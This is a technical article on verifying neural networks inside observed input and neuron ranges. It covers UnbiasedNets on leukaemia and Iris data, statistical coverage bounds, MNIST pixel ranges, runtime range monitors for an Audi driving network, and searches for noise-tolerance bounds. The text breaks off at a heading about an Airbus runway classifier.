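The main risk in generating data is giving an input the wrong label, which trains the network on a false example. A range that is too narrow only makes the new data less varied, so an engineer who is unsure of a class's true range should choose a narrower one. Assuming a tolerance of zero is therefore a cautious choice.

The feature ranges determine which inputs a proof covers. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), a paper on training fair networks, describes verification as a search for a violation within the known range of each feature. Narrower ranges make a proof easier to find but less useful. An analyst who is unsure of the true range should use a wider one and accept that the verifier may time out or find a counterexample.

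| Change to the ranges | Effect on generated data | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower | Fewer wrong labels, less variety | Easier to find, covers fewer inputs |
| Wider | More wrong labels, more variety | Harder to find, covers more inputs |

The zero-tolerance fallback leaves no margin at the edges of the region. Suppose the highest reading for a gene in the training data is 5,000. If the patient with that reading gives another sample and the instrument reads 1% too high, the new reading of 5,050 falls outside the region, and the proof doesn't apply to it even though the patient's own data helped define the region. A runtime check of each input against the limits could flag the reading, but it could not extend the proof to cover it.

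Ranges made for data generation are also unsuitable for proofs because they differ from class to class. An analyst might try to prove that the network classifies every input in the box for class A as A. In the four-input example, the verifier would return (0, 1) as a counterexample, even though this input belongs to class B and the network classifies it correctly. For a proof, it makes more sense to combine the ranges of all classes, skip the tightening, and choose a property that should hold throughout the box. As with ACAS Xu, this property has to come from knowledge of the task.

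Limits can also come from domain knowledge. The fairness verifier *Fairify* (2022), which checks whether a network treats similar people alike, sets each feature's lower and upper limits this way. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) addresses the related task of calculating how likely a network is to give a certain answer. For real fairness checks, it advises against fitting the assumed input distribution to the network's own training data and recommends that domain experts construct it. The same reasoning applies to ranges. If the training data lack a certain kind of patient, the network has never learned from such patients, and limits taken from the same data may exclude them from the proof as well.

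### Results on leukaemia and Iris

Naseer tested the framework on two small datasets. The leukaemia network had the same design as before. The Iris network had two hidden layers of 15 ReLUs and used 120 flowers for training and 30 for testing, with equal numbers of each species. The noise ranged from 1% to 40% of the input values, and the search for counterexamples was limited to five minutes per input.

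She compared UnbiasedNets with four standard ways of balancing class sizes. Random undersampling deletes inputs from the larger classes, and random oversampling duplicates inputs from the smaller ones. SMOTE and ADASYN create new inputs for the smaller classes near existing ones. The table gives each method's average bias score over ten repetitions, with the standard deviation. A lower score means less bias.

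| Training data | Leukaemia | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| UnbiasedNets | 0.1236 ± 0.05 | 0.4906 ± 0.15 |
| SMOTE | 0.1452 ± 0.08 | 0.7709 ± 0.72 |
| Random undersampling | 0.1710 ± 0.07 | 0.5042 ± 0.11 |
| Random oversampling | 0.2213 ± 0.07 | 0.8059 ± 0.36 |
| Original | 0.2228 | 0.4732 |
| ADASYN | 0.2434 ± 0.06 | Not suitable |

On the leukaemia data, UnbiasedNets reduced the score by about 45%, the largest reduction of any method. But its lead over SMOTE was only 0.02, while individual runs typically differed from their average by 0.05 to 0.08, so ten runs are too few to show which of the two is better. The original data have a single score without a standard deviation, so it is unclear how much the score would change from retraining the network on the same data.

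The leukaemia test set has only 14 AML samples, so one patient can make a large difference. If the score counts each sample once, misclassifying three AML samples instead of two raises the AML ratio from 0.17 to 0.27. This change is slightly larger than the improvement from 0.2228 to 0.1236.

On Iris, the average score rose from 0.4732 to 0.4906. The increase is well within the variation between runs, so the data show neither an improvement nor a clear deterioration. UnbiasedNets scored better on Iris than the other methods, but leaving the data alone produced an even lower score, although Naseer describes the scores of UnbiasedNets as the best on both datasets.

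The comparison on Iris was also uneven. The standard methods need classes of different sizes, but the Iris classes are equal in size, so Naseer first made them unequal by deleting half of the flowers at random. She acknowledges that this loss of data may partly explain why oversampling and SMOTE did poorly. In her conclusion, she credits UnbiasedNets with "some success" compared with the other methods, which fits the evidence better than the earlier claim.

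The time limit could have distorted the scores too. On a similar leukaemia network, the original FANNet took up to 2.4 hours on average to complete a proof for one input, while FANNet+ took less than a second. The published description doesn't specify which of the two formal models the experiments used, or how inputs are scored when the search times out. If these inputs count as correctly classified, the score will miss some failures in classes whose inputs are hard to check.

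Another experiment in the 2023 paper tested two parts of the framework separately on the leukaemia data, again with ten repetitions. One set of networks trained on the original data plus generated AML inputs, and another trained on the data after the framework had removed similar ALL inputs. Removing inputs reduced the bias most, followed by generating inputs, which did slightly better than the complete framework. The developers still recommend using both parts, because removal alone leaves the network with less training data, and generation alone may add inputs that closely resemble existing ones.

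None of these experiments isolates the zero-tolerance fallback. The leukaemia classifier in the FANNet study had a known tolerance of 11%, so a network like it would not normally need the fallback. The Iris results don't include the tolerance the framework used. A trial on handwritten digits did not produce a retrained network whose bias could be compared.

A simple, direct test would be to generate one leukaemia dataset with ranges widened by the measured tolerance and another with the tolerance set to zero, keep every other setting the same, and train ten networks on each. The difference might be small, because the step that reduced bias most, removing similar inputs, does not use the feature ranges. Even a good result for zero would only show that the fallback is adequate for generating training data. To test it as a basis for proofs, an engineer would have to measure how many of the inputs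 a network receives in use fall inside the observed ranges.

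## Leukaemia genes and handwritten digits: what observed feature ranges leave out and let in

A proof that uses observed feature ranges as input limits covers a new input only if every feature lies inside its range. How often that happens depends mainly on how many samples were used to set the ranges, so it can be estimated for the leukaemia data without the gene readings. For handwritten digits, there is also the problem that the ranges exclude almost nothing in the middle of the image, yet a single speck in a corner can put an image outside them.

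### The chance that a new patient falls outside

Suppose a gene has n recorded readings and a new patient's reading arrives. If all n + 1 readings are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest. The new one is therefore the largest with probability 1/(n + 1), and the smallest with the same probability. The chance that it falls outside the earlier range is:

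*2 / (n + 1)*

The chance that a new reading falls outside the observed range doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Ties between readings can only lower that chance, because a new reading equal to the old maximum is still inside the range.

The leukaemia training set has 27 ALL patients and 11 AML patients, and UnbiasedNets finds the ranges for each class separately. For any one gene, a new ALL patient therefore has a 2/28 = 7.1% chance of falling outside the ALL range, and a new AML patient has a 2/12 = 16.7% chance of falling outside the AML range.

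The classifier reads five genes, and one reading outside its range puts the patient outside the box. Adding the five chances gives an upper bound, because the sum counts a patient twice who is outside on two genes. The true chance depends on how the genes vary together:

| Chance of leaving the box | ALL (27 patients) | AML (11 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| One gene | 7.1% | 16.7% |
| Five genes that rise and fall in perfect step | 7.1% | 16.7% |
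| Five independent genes | 31% | 60% |
| Five genes, upper bound | 36% | 83% |

These percentages are calculated from the sample counts, because the UnbiasedNets paper doesn't report how many test patients lie inside the ranges. If the genes were independent, about 6 of the 20 ALL test patients and 8 of the 14 AML test patients would lie outside the box for their own class. Anyone with the data could check this by counting.

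The true figures may be higher than calculated. If the filter that chose these five genes used the training samples, part of the separation between the two types may be due to chance, and new patients' values would fall outside the ranges more often.

A single box for both classes suits a proof better. It is based on 38 patients, so the upper bound falls to 10/39, or about 26%. This bound assumes that new patients have the same mix of diseases as the training set, but 29% of the training set had AML, compared with 41% of the test set.

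With five features, the upper bound is 10/(n + 1), so lowering it to 1% takes 999 patients. Separate boxes for the two classes would need 999 patients in each class.

### Tolerance intervals and the scenario approach

The figure 2/(n + 1) is an average over all the groups of n patients a hospital might have recorded. Eleven patients with unusually similar readings would give a much narrower range than average, and no one could tell this from their data.

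Statisticians deal with this kind of bad luck by attaching a confidence level to the range. The result is a tolerance interval, which has nothing to do with a network's noise tolerance. As NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals for Any Data Nonparametric* explains, a confidence interval usually concerns a single quantity such as a population's mean, while a tolerance interval concerns a proportion of the population itself. Samuel Wilks worked out in 1941 how many samples such an interval needs. If it runs from the smallest to the largest of n independent draws from a continuous distribution, the confidence that it contains at least a share p of the population is:

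*1 − npⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)pⁿ*

With 11 AML patients, we can be 95% confident only that the observed range of a single gene covers at least about 64% of all AML patients, so it could easily miss a third of them. With 27 ALL patients, the share rises to about 84%. Covering 99% of patients with the same confidence would require data from 473 patients.

The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced in the 2000s, handles several limits at once. It takes an optimisation problem whose constraints depend on an uncertain quantity, draws random samples of that quantity, and solves the problem for those samples alone. Control engineers still use it. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), each sample is one possible course of the disturbances acting on a machine.

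Finding the box of feature extremes is a problem of this kind. The task is to choose a lower and an upper limit for each of five genes, making the total width as small as possible while keeping every recorded patient inside. That means choosing d = 10 numbers. According to O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, the average chance that a new sample violates the solution is at most:

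*d / (n + 1)*

For the box this is 10/(n + 1), the same bound as before. The theory also bounds the probability that more than a share ε of the population lies outside the box. This is at most the probability that an event with chance ε occurs fewer than d times in n draws. Limiting the share outside to 1% with 95% confidence takes about 1,570 patients, while limiting the average share to 1% takes 999.

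*Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) lists the main assumptions. The samples must be drawn independently from one distribution, which may be unknown. Each sample's constraint must also be convex in the numbers to be chosen. Boxes meet this condition because if two boxes both contain a patient, any box whose limits are a weighted average of theirs also contains that patient.

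These bounds concern only the inputs, but an analyst can combine them with a proof. If a verifier proves a property throughout a box built from 999 patients, the proof covers, on average, at least 99% of new patients from the same population. The zero-tolerance fallback can support a claim of this form if the analyst reports the number of samples, but it can't support a claim about every patient.

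### Outliers and changed populations

A single typing error can greatly widen a range. If a gene's highest reading is 5,000 and someone enters it as 50,000, the upper limit rises tenfold. The box then covers more patients, but the verifier also has to search a large region that no real reading will occupy, and it may time out or find an irrelevant counterexample there.

The outlier step in UnbiasedNets is unlikely to catch this error, because it trims only the most tightly clustered features, and a gene with one extreme reading will probably not be among them.

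A tolerance interval can leave out extreme observed values and still give a known average chance that a new value will fall outside it. Kirkpatrick, a statistician at the manufacturer Bendix, describes intervals that run from the r-th smallest to the s-th largest of n values, for which this chance is (r + s)/(n + 1). With 999 patients, dropping the highest and lowest readings of a gene raises the chance from 0.2% to 0.4%. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that the number of samples to discard has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Dropping values also removes real patients with rare readings, for whom a proof might matter most.

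A change of population is more serious, because it breaks the assumption behind all these formulas. Suppose 1,000 readings of a gene follow a bell curve, and the hospital then buys an instrument that reads one standard deviation too high. The chance that a new reading falls outside the old range rises from 0.2% to about 1.7%, and collecting more readings from the old instrument would not correct the shift.

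MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, exists partly because of such a change. According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the US standards agency NIST had designated one collection of digits for training and another for testing. The training digits, written by Census Bureau employees, were much cleaner than the test digits, written by high-school students. MNIST mixes digits from both collections.

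### Pixel ranges in MNIST

Naseer and colleagues tried UnbiasedNets on MNIST in an appendix to their paper. They trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on the 60,000 training images, and it classified 98.78% of the 10,000 test images correctly. They then attacked each test image once with the fast gradient sign method, instead of using a formal verifier. This method shifts every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. The bias score was 0.84, although the ten classes have similar numbers of images. This score is not comparable with those for leukaemia and Iris, because the search for errors was different and the paper doesn't give the amount of noise.

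They got no further than this because the pixel ranges were too wide to generate realistic digits. This is clearest near the centre of the image. UNSW's *Unsupervised Learning*, a university lecture, lists how much each pixel in MNIST's 28 × 28 images varies over 36,000 training images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one pixel next to the centre has a standard deviation of 0.446. A standard deviation can't exceed half the range, so this pixel's range covers at least 89% of the scale and barely narrows the values a generator or verifier has to consider.

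Drawing each pixel at random from such ranges produces an image resembling television static. Only 19% of the pixel values in the real images are above zero, or about 150 pixels per image, compared with around 700 in a random draw.

The observed ranges are too narrow for pixels near the border of the image. The creators of MNIST scaled each digit to fit a square of 20 × 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass in the middle of the larger image, so the corners stay empty. In notebook.community's *deeplearning mnist introduction*, a program that discards constant inputs kept 717 of the 784 pixels, so the other 67 never vary in the training images and have an observed range of 0 to 0.

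This number depends on how many images are included. In UNSW's 36,000 images, 76 pixels are constant. Over all 70,000 training and test images, *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports 65. Two pixels that were always black in training are therefore lit in at least one test image, and any such image lies outside the box of training ranges.

A proof inside the box doesn't cover an image with a faint speck in a corner, even though a person would not notice the speck. If each of the 67 pixels had just a 1% chance of picking up some noise, 49% of images would fall outside the box. In a fully connected network, ordinary training also leaves the weights of an always-zero pixel at their random starting values. The ranges therefore exclude inputs on which the network's output depends partly on those random values. LeNet-5 is less affected because it applies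 the same weights across the whole image.

Other image sets may have fewer pixels that never or hardly ever change. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) notes that MNIST has far more of them than Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

### Sixty thousand images, about 550 writers

The scenario approach appears reassuring for MNIST. No pixel can be darker than black, so if every pixel is black in at least one image, only the 784 upper limits matter. With 60,000 independent images, the average chance that a new image falls outside the box would be at most 784/60,001, or about 1.3%.

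However, the images are not independent, because each writer contributed many of them. *Cold Case* (2019), which reconstructed how MNIST was made, found that 250 students wrote almost half of the training images. Census Bureau employees wrote the other 30,950. In the test set, 48 employees wrote 4,999 images, or about 104 each, so the employees in the training set probably numbered about 300. Counting writers instead of images gives a sample size of roughly 550. The bound on the chance that a new writer produces an image outside the box is then 784/551, which is more than 100% and so guarantees nothing. The same would apply to a medical dataset with many readings from each of a few patients.

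The assumption of a single distribution is also doubtful. *Spectral smooth tests for goodness-of-fit* (2023) found that the training and test images differ in distribution (p < 0.001). With this many images, even a small difference can produce a p-value that low. The test also treated the images as independent, so part of the difference may reflect the different writers.

### What separate ranges ignore

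The box lets in static mainly because it treats every pixel separately. In a real digit, a bright pixel usually belongs to a stroke and has bright neighbours, but the box also allows a bright pixel surrounded by black ones.

Suppose two readings each run from 0 to 100 but never differ by more than 10. The realistic pairs then form a diagonal band that fills 19% of the square defined by the two ranges. With five readings that all stay within 10 of one another, the realistic combinations fill only 0.046% of the corresponding box. A verifier that searches the whole box may therefore find a counterexample that no patient could produce.

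Correlation also means that fewer patients fall outside the box, as the leukaemia table shows, because correlated features tend to leave their ranges together. A box built from strongly correlated features therefore covers new inputs well, but most of the inputs it contains are unrealistic.

UnbiasedNets tries to filter out unrealistic inputs by comparing correlations, but this check could not work on MNIST. The method normally sets the allowed difference by comparing the training and test data. On MNIST, Naseer and colleagues found a percentage difference on the order of 10,000, which they attribute to the varied ways images can be transformed. Another likely cause is that a percentage difference becomes very large when the starting value is near zero. If two pixels have a correlation of 0.0001 in one set and 0.01 in the other, the difference is 9,900%, although both values are negligible.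 For the constant pixels, correlation is undefined because its formula divides by the standard deviation, which is zero. In UNSW's lecture, a similar problem stopped a standard analysis of the images with an error about a "constant/zero column".

### Hulls, clusters and a single limit

The convex hull of a set of samples is the set of all their weighted averages. It follows the diagonal band in the example above, so it accounts for correlation. In UnbiasedNets' four-input example, the hull of each class also excludes the inputs of the other. But a hull leaves out far more than a box when samples are few. If AML readings are symmetric about their average, James Wendel's 1962 theorem implies that even a patient with exactly average readings on all five genes falls outside the hull of 11 others 38% of the time, compared with at most 0.5% for the box. A hull also includes blends of samples, such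 as a faint 3 laid over a faint 8.

A simpler remedy keeps the box and limits the difference between each pair of features. In the example of five readings that stay within 10 of one another, this removes all the unrealistic combinations. The limits are linear, so a verifier can handle them easily. However, each limit also depends on the data, so the scenario approach needs more samples for the same guarantee.

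An analyst can also group the samples into clusters and draw a smaller box around each one. The k-means method picks several centres at random, assigns each sample to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The result depends on the random start, and UNSW's three runs on MNIST digits ended with slightly different clusters. Choosing clusters and limits from the same samples also breaks the convexity assumption. To keep the guarantee, the analyst has to find the centres with one part of the data and set the limits with another.

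An analyst could also reduce the number of limits by fixing the shape of the box beforehand, from domain knowledge or from other patients, and using the recorded patients only to decide how far to enlarge it. Just one number would then depend on the data. Conformal prediction, which O'Sullivan and colleagues connect with the scenario approach, similarly scores how unusual each sample is and sets a single limit on that score.

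The table compares these options for five features.

| Region | Limits set by the data | Samples needed for an average of at most 1% outside |
|---|---|---|
| Box with a fixed shape | 1 | 99 |
| Box of feature extremes | 10 | 999 |
| Box with limits on all pairwise differences | 30 | 2,999 |
| Ten cluster boxes, with centres fixed beforehand | 100 | 9,999 |

If the box's shape is fixed, even the 11 AML patients would be enough to reduce the average chance of a new patient falling outside it to at most 8.3%. But one unusual reading enlarges the box in every direction, so a badly chosen shape can make it too large to verify.

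## A driving network verified inside observed ranges, with a check while it runs

A program can catch inputs that a proof does not cover by comparing each one with the proof's limits while the network runs. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a check for a driving network developed by Audi. Like the zero-tolerance fallback, the method takes ranges from recorded data, but it applies them to neurons inside the network instead of to the inputs. The proof assumes that the neurons stay within these ranges, and the check tests that assumption on every image.

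### Why pixel limits were unworkable

The Audi network uses a camera image to calculate the next point the car should drive to (a waypoint) and the direction it should face. It is a backup for the car's main vision system.

An engineer might want to prove that the network never steers far left when the road bends right. The verifier then needs a mathematical description of every image that shows a right bend. Nobody can write this as limits on pixel values, because the same bend looks different at night, in rain or from another lane. Letting each pixel take any legal value would also include images of static and of left bends, where steering left is correct.

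*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the usual workaround of drawing a small region around each training image. However, a training set may contain hundreds of millions of items, too many to write into a specification. The network's size is also a problem for the verifier, because a network of this kind can have millions of input pixels and neurons.

### Starting the proof near the output

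Cheng and colleagues avoid both problems by starting the proof at a late layer:

1. Run the network on the recorded images and note the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a layer near the output.
2. Label each image according to whether it shows a right bend, and train a small second network, the characterizer, to predict this label from the same neurons.
3. Ask a verifier whether any values within the recorded ranges make the characterizer report a right bend while the remaining layers steer far left.
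4. In operation, check on every image whether each neuron stays within its range, and raise a warning if one does not.

The verifier can ignore all the earlier layers because an image affects the steering only through the values of these neurons. If no values within the ranges lead to dangerous steering, no image that produces values within them does either. The monitor reads the values that the network computed, so rounding errors in the earlier layers do not weaken the proof, though rounding errors in the later layers still matter.

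An analyst could instead calculate limits that hold for every possible image. The proof would then need no monitor, but the limits may be too loose to prove anything. Recorded ranges are usually narrower, but a new image may exceed them, so a monitor must check for this. Computer scientists call this second approach assume-guarantee verification. They prove a property under an assumption and have another component check that assumption.

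### What the guarantee depends on

The resulting guarantee is a conditional:

*If every monitored neuron is within its recorded range and the characterizer reports a right bend, the network does not steer far left.*

Without the monitor, this statement would still be true, but nobody would know whether it applied to the current image, and the car would follow the network's command either way. An estimate of how often new images leave the ranges, as in the previous section, would not identify which images do. A proof that relied on UnbiasedNets' feature ranges without a monitor would have the same weakness.

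The monitor does not check whether the characterizer is right. If the characterizer misses a right bend, the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characterizer misses it, and they give the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ. This can make the guarantee sound stronger than it is, because γ is a share of all images, including those without a right bend. Suppose that 10% of images show a right bend and the characterizer misses 5% of those. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee has a probability of 99.5%, even though the proof leaves out 5% of the right bends.

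Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, address proofs that rely on several assumptions. They write the condition for safety as a logical formula and use that formula to combine confidence estimates from separate monitors. Applying this method to the driving network would require a second monitor that estimates whether the characterizer is right.

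### An example with two neurons

Suppose the chosen layer has two neurons, a and b. Over the recorded images, a ranged from 0 to 4 and b from 0 to 2. The characterizer reports a right bend when a − b is at least 1, and the remaining layers compute:

*steering = 2a − 3b*

Negative values steer left, and anything below −2 counts as far left. When the characterizer reports a right bend, a is at least b + 1, so the steering is at least 2(b + 1) − 3b, or 2 − b. Within the recorded ranges b is at most 2, so the steering is never below 0, which proves the property.

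One new image gives a = 3 and b = 1, both inside their ranges. The characterizer reports a right bend, and the steering is 3, to the right. Another image gives a = 7 and b = 6. The characterizer again reports a right bend, but the steering is −4, far left. This does not contradict the proof, because both neurons are outside their ranges. The monitor raises a warning, so the car can reject the command instead of steering far left on a right-hand bend.

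### What Cheng and colleagues proved

The images were recorded on one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. Cheng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to prove some properties under the range assumption, including that the network never steers far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead on such a road.

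They suspect that the network is the main reason. Another possible reason is that the ranges allow combinations of values that no image produces. In the two-neuron example, a = 3 and b = 2 lie within the ranges and give a steering value of 0 (straight ahead), but perhaps no real image produces this pair. Finding an image on which the network makes the mistake would settle the question.

The paper does not give the number of neurons in the verified part, and the five neurons its diagram shows at the 17th layer are only an illustration. The result therefore shows that the method can work on an industrial network, but not how large a part a verifier can handle. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor.

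Starting at a late layer also limits which properties an engineer can state. Cheng and colleagues tried to train a characterizer to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes, but it did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network discards information it does not need for its output, so the late layers may no longer contain it.

### Detection and false alarms

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) used similar ranges to detect unfamiliar images. Their monitor groups each class's training images into clusters and records a box for each cluster, which is a range of values for each neuron. It accepts a new image only if the neuron values lie in one of the predicted class's boxes. To test the monitor, they trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and treated images of the remaining classes as unfamiliar.

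They present the detection and false-alarm rates only as bar charts but describe the pattern in the text. Adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes necessarily removed the false alarms, and often barely reduced detection. The monitor took less than a millisecond per image. They also tried octagons, which are boxes with added limits on pairs of neurons. On handwritten digits, boxes in four layers detected more unfamiliar images than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

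*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for a newer version of the check. This version adds up how far an image's features lie outside the boxes and warns when the total exceeds a threshold. The table shows results for the variant that weights these distances by the network's class probabilities. Each figure is the share of familiar images that trigger a false alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

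| Familiar images | False alarms, very different unfamiliar images | False alarms, similar unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43% | 57% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 22% | 57% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 23% | 68% |

These rates would be far too high for a car that had to react to every warning. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors a driving network that locates objects in three dimensions, has the same difficulty. Its strongest version had a false-alarm rate of 24% when it caught half of the cases it was meant to flag, and 76% when it caught 95%.

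A monitor that supports a proof has an easier task, because it only compares numbers with fixed limits. It catches every value outside the ranges, however familiar the image is. But if the threshold that Yahiaoui and colleagues use were above zero, the monitor would accept some values outside the ranges, where the proof does not apply.

### Unfamiliar images inside the ranges

An unfamiliar image can produce neuron values within the observed ranges. If a photograph of roadworks gives a = 3 and b = 1 in the two-neuron example, the monitor raises no alarm. The guarantee still holds, because the verifier checked every pair of values within the ranges, whatever image produces them.

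The characterizer may misclassify such an image. Suppose a snow-covered right bend gives a = 0 and b = 2. Both values are within their ranges, so the monitor gives no warning. But a − b is −2, so the characterizer does not report a right bend, and the steering is −6, which is far left. The conditional is still true, but it applies only when the characterizer reports a right bend, so it does not cover this image.

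Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another novelty detector in parallel to catch unfamiliar inputs that stay inside the boxes. Monitoring several layers also helps, because an image must then look ordinary in all of them. On handwritten digits with few known classes, a combination of layers detected more novel inputs than any single layer. Neither remedy guarantees that the characterizer is right.

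### What happens after an alarm

A warning protects the car only if the car has something safe to do next. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) suggests reducing the system's functions or driving more cautiously. The Audi network is a standby, so if the main system is working, the car can ignore the network's output after a warning. If the main system has already failed, the car needs a third option, such as slowing to a stop, and the proof does not show that that option is safe.

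Frequent false alarms make any such response disruptive. Cheng tested a monitor on a laboratory race track, where a network calculated waypoints from camera images. In its best setting, the ordinary monitor raised a false alarm on 0.62% of images. At 30 images a second, that would average about one false alarm every five seconds, though they would probably come in clusters.

A monitor needs more than a low false-alarm rate to be useful. *RESCUE* (2026) examined whether stopping a robot after a warning did more good than harm. One monitor had a target false-alarm rate of 5% but averaged 26.5% in use. Another had a rate of only 2.3%, yet acting on its warnings still did more harm than good. Warnings also tended to come too late for the robot to recover. All 262 failures in this dataset were tasks that ran out of time, so the trade-off would be different for a car that might crash.

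### Widening the ranges

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to widen the ranges. In the two-neuron example, an image with a = 5 and b = 1 triggers an alarm even though the network steers safely to the right. The table shows what happens to this image and the earlier dangerous one when the upper limits increase.

| Upper limits (a, b) | Lowest steering on a reported right bend | Property proved? | Alarm for safe image (5, 1)? | Alarm for dangerous image (7, 6)? |
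|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 (recorded) | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6, 3 | −1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8, 4 | −2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 12, 6 | −4 | No | No | No |

Widening the recorded limits moderately removes the false alarm, and the property can still be proved. At three times the recorded limits, the property is false and the monitor accepts the dangerous image. In a real network, the verifier might time out well before the limits were wide enough to make the property false.

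Cheng widens the ranges to allow for an amount of noise that the engineer chooses. For each training image, the method calculates the lowest and highest values that each neuron could take under that noise and extends the ranges to include them. An image that differs from a training image by no more than the chosen amount therefore never triggers a warning. If the engineer chooses zero, the ranges stay as observed. The engineer can choose the amount from what is known about the sensor, so the method does not require the network's noise tolerance.

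On the race track, this change cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate, which Cheng does not state. Some other monitors had no false alarms, but they rarely warned of anything.

Engineers can also widen the ranges after an alarm and repeat the proof. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, did this with a one-tenth-scale car. They recorded the range of each neuron's values after the image-processing layers, added a buffer and let the car drive. Whenever a value left its range, they recorded the wider range for a second verification.

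Much of the old proof remains usable after the input range is widened. In the paper's worked example, the earlier proof covered every value of a later neuron up to 12. With the wider inputs, a quick estimate put this neuron's maximum at 12.4, above that limit, but an exact calculation put it at 6.2, so the proof for the remaining layers still applied. In four trials, verification after widening took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time.

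Someone still has to decide whether the image that caused the alarm belongs in the region. If a dirty lens caused the alarm, widening the ranges to include the image would stop the monitor from warning about similar dirt.

Another approach is to verify small regions during operation. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) estimates which states a system could reach next and checks the safety conditions only there. It worked with little added computation in a satellite rendezvous case study. This avoids a proof over one wide region, but the monitor detects a violation only when the system is already close to it, so the system must still have time to respond.

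### Regions in a compressed image space

Verification can also start from a compressed description of the image. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) train one network to compress each image from a driving simulator into a few numbers, called a code, and another to rebuild the image from its code. For each group of driving actions, they draw a convex hull around sample codes and enlarge it slightly. A verifier then checks the rebuilding network and the driving network together for every code in the hull.

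The proof therefore covers rebuilt images, not the camera images. To connect the two, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the driving network responds almost identically to an image and its rebuilt version, and they aim for a difference of about 1%. The recorded data can support this assumption but cannot prove it for new images.

The hull may also be small, because it is built only from samples within two standard deviations of the average. One of the paper's datasets uses codes of eight numbers. If those codes follow a bell curve with the same spread in all eight directions, and distance is measured in a straight line, as in the paper's formula, only about 14% of them are that close to the average. To use such a proof on the road, a car would have to check that each new image's code lies in the hull and that the driving network gives nearly the same output for the rebuilt image as for the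 original.

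## An Airbus runway classifier: bounding a tolerance that is too costly to compute exactly

When a network's noise tolerance is unknown, an analyst can report a lower limit from a proof and an upper limit from a counterexample, instead of recording the tolerance as zero, as UnbiasedNets does. Both limits may take little computing time to find. Airbus engineers and university researchers obtained such limits for a network that recognises objects on runways.

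### Narrowing the interval

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network withstands 5% noise and has found a counterexample at 20%. If a check at 10% finishes, it will move either the lower or the upper limit on the network's tolerance to 10%. If the check times out, neither limit changes, and the analyst has to try another level.

For a whole network, the upper limit is easier to obtain because it takes only one counterexample for one seed, while the lower limit requires a proof for every seed. These proofs can need little computation if the noise is small. At 1% noise, each leukaemia seed has only 243 noise patterns, so 7,776 runs cover all 32 seeds. At 40%, a single seed has 14 million times as many patterns. An analyst with time for only the 1% check could record a tolerance of at least 1% for whole-percentage noise. A proof that also covers fractional noise should be easy at this level,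 because few ReLUs are unstable, and it would be enough for a laboratory whose instruments are accurate to within 1%.

Analysts can also look for limits on one feature at a time. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe a version with separate limits for increases and decreases. This could test whether the leukaemia network is less sensitive to an increase in the fifth gene, but it would not cover errors in several genes at once.

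### Which levels to try first

FANNet starts at high noise and works down. In steps of one percentage point, a downward search from 40% checks 30 levels to reach a proof at 11%, while an upward search from 1% checks 12. Bisection, which always tries the middle of the remaining interval, checks only six levels: 40%, 20%, 10%, 15%, 12% and 11%.

Total run time depends on more than the number of checks, because a proof usually takes longer than finding a counterexample. Bisection needs two proofs, compared with 11 for the upward search. However, it soon reaches levels close to the true tolerance, where run times tend to become prohibitive, according to *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026). An analyst who stopped bisection after three checks would know that the tolerance is at least 10% and below 20%.

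Bisection needs a starting noise level that is above the tolerance. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) looks for one by doubling the noise until a proof fails, then bisects. Its search lowers the noise after any failed proof, including one that ran out of time, so the resulting upper limit may only be a level at which the method could not finish. This doesn't matter in the paper, which uses the search to select difficult test questions, but an analyst who wants a true upper limit should lower it only after finding a counterexample.

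Searching downwards has the advantage that a verifier can reuse what it has learned. While checking one noise level, it learns that certain combinations of neuron settings cannot lead to a counterexample. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses these findings at lower noise, where they remain true because the smaller region contains no new inputs. They may be false at higher noise.

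### A classifier for objects on the runway

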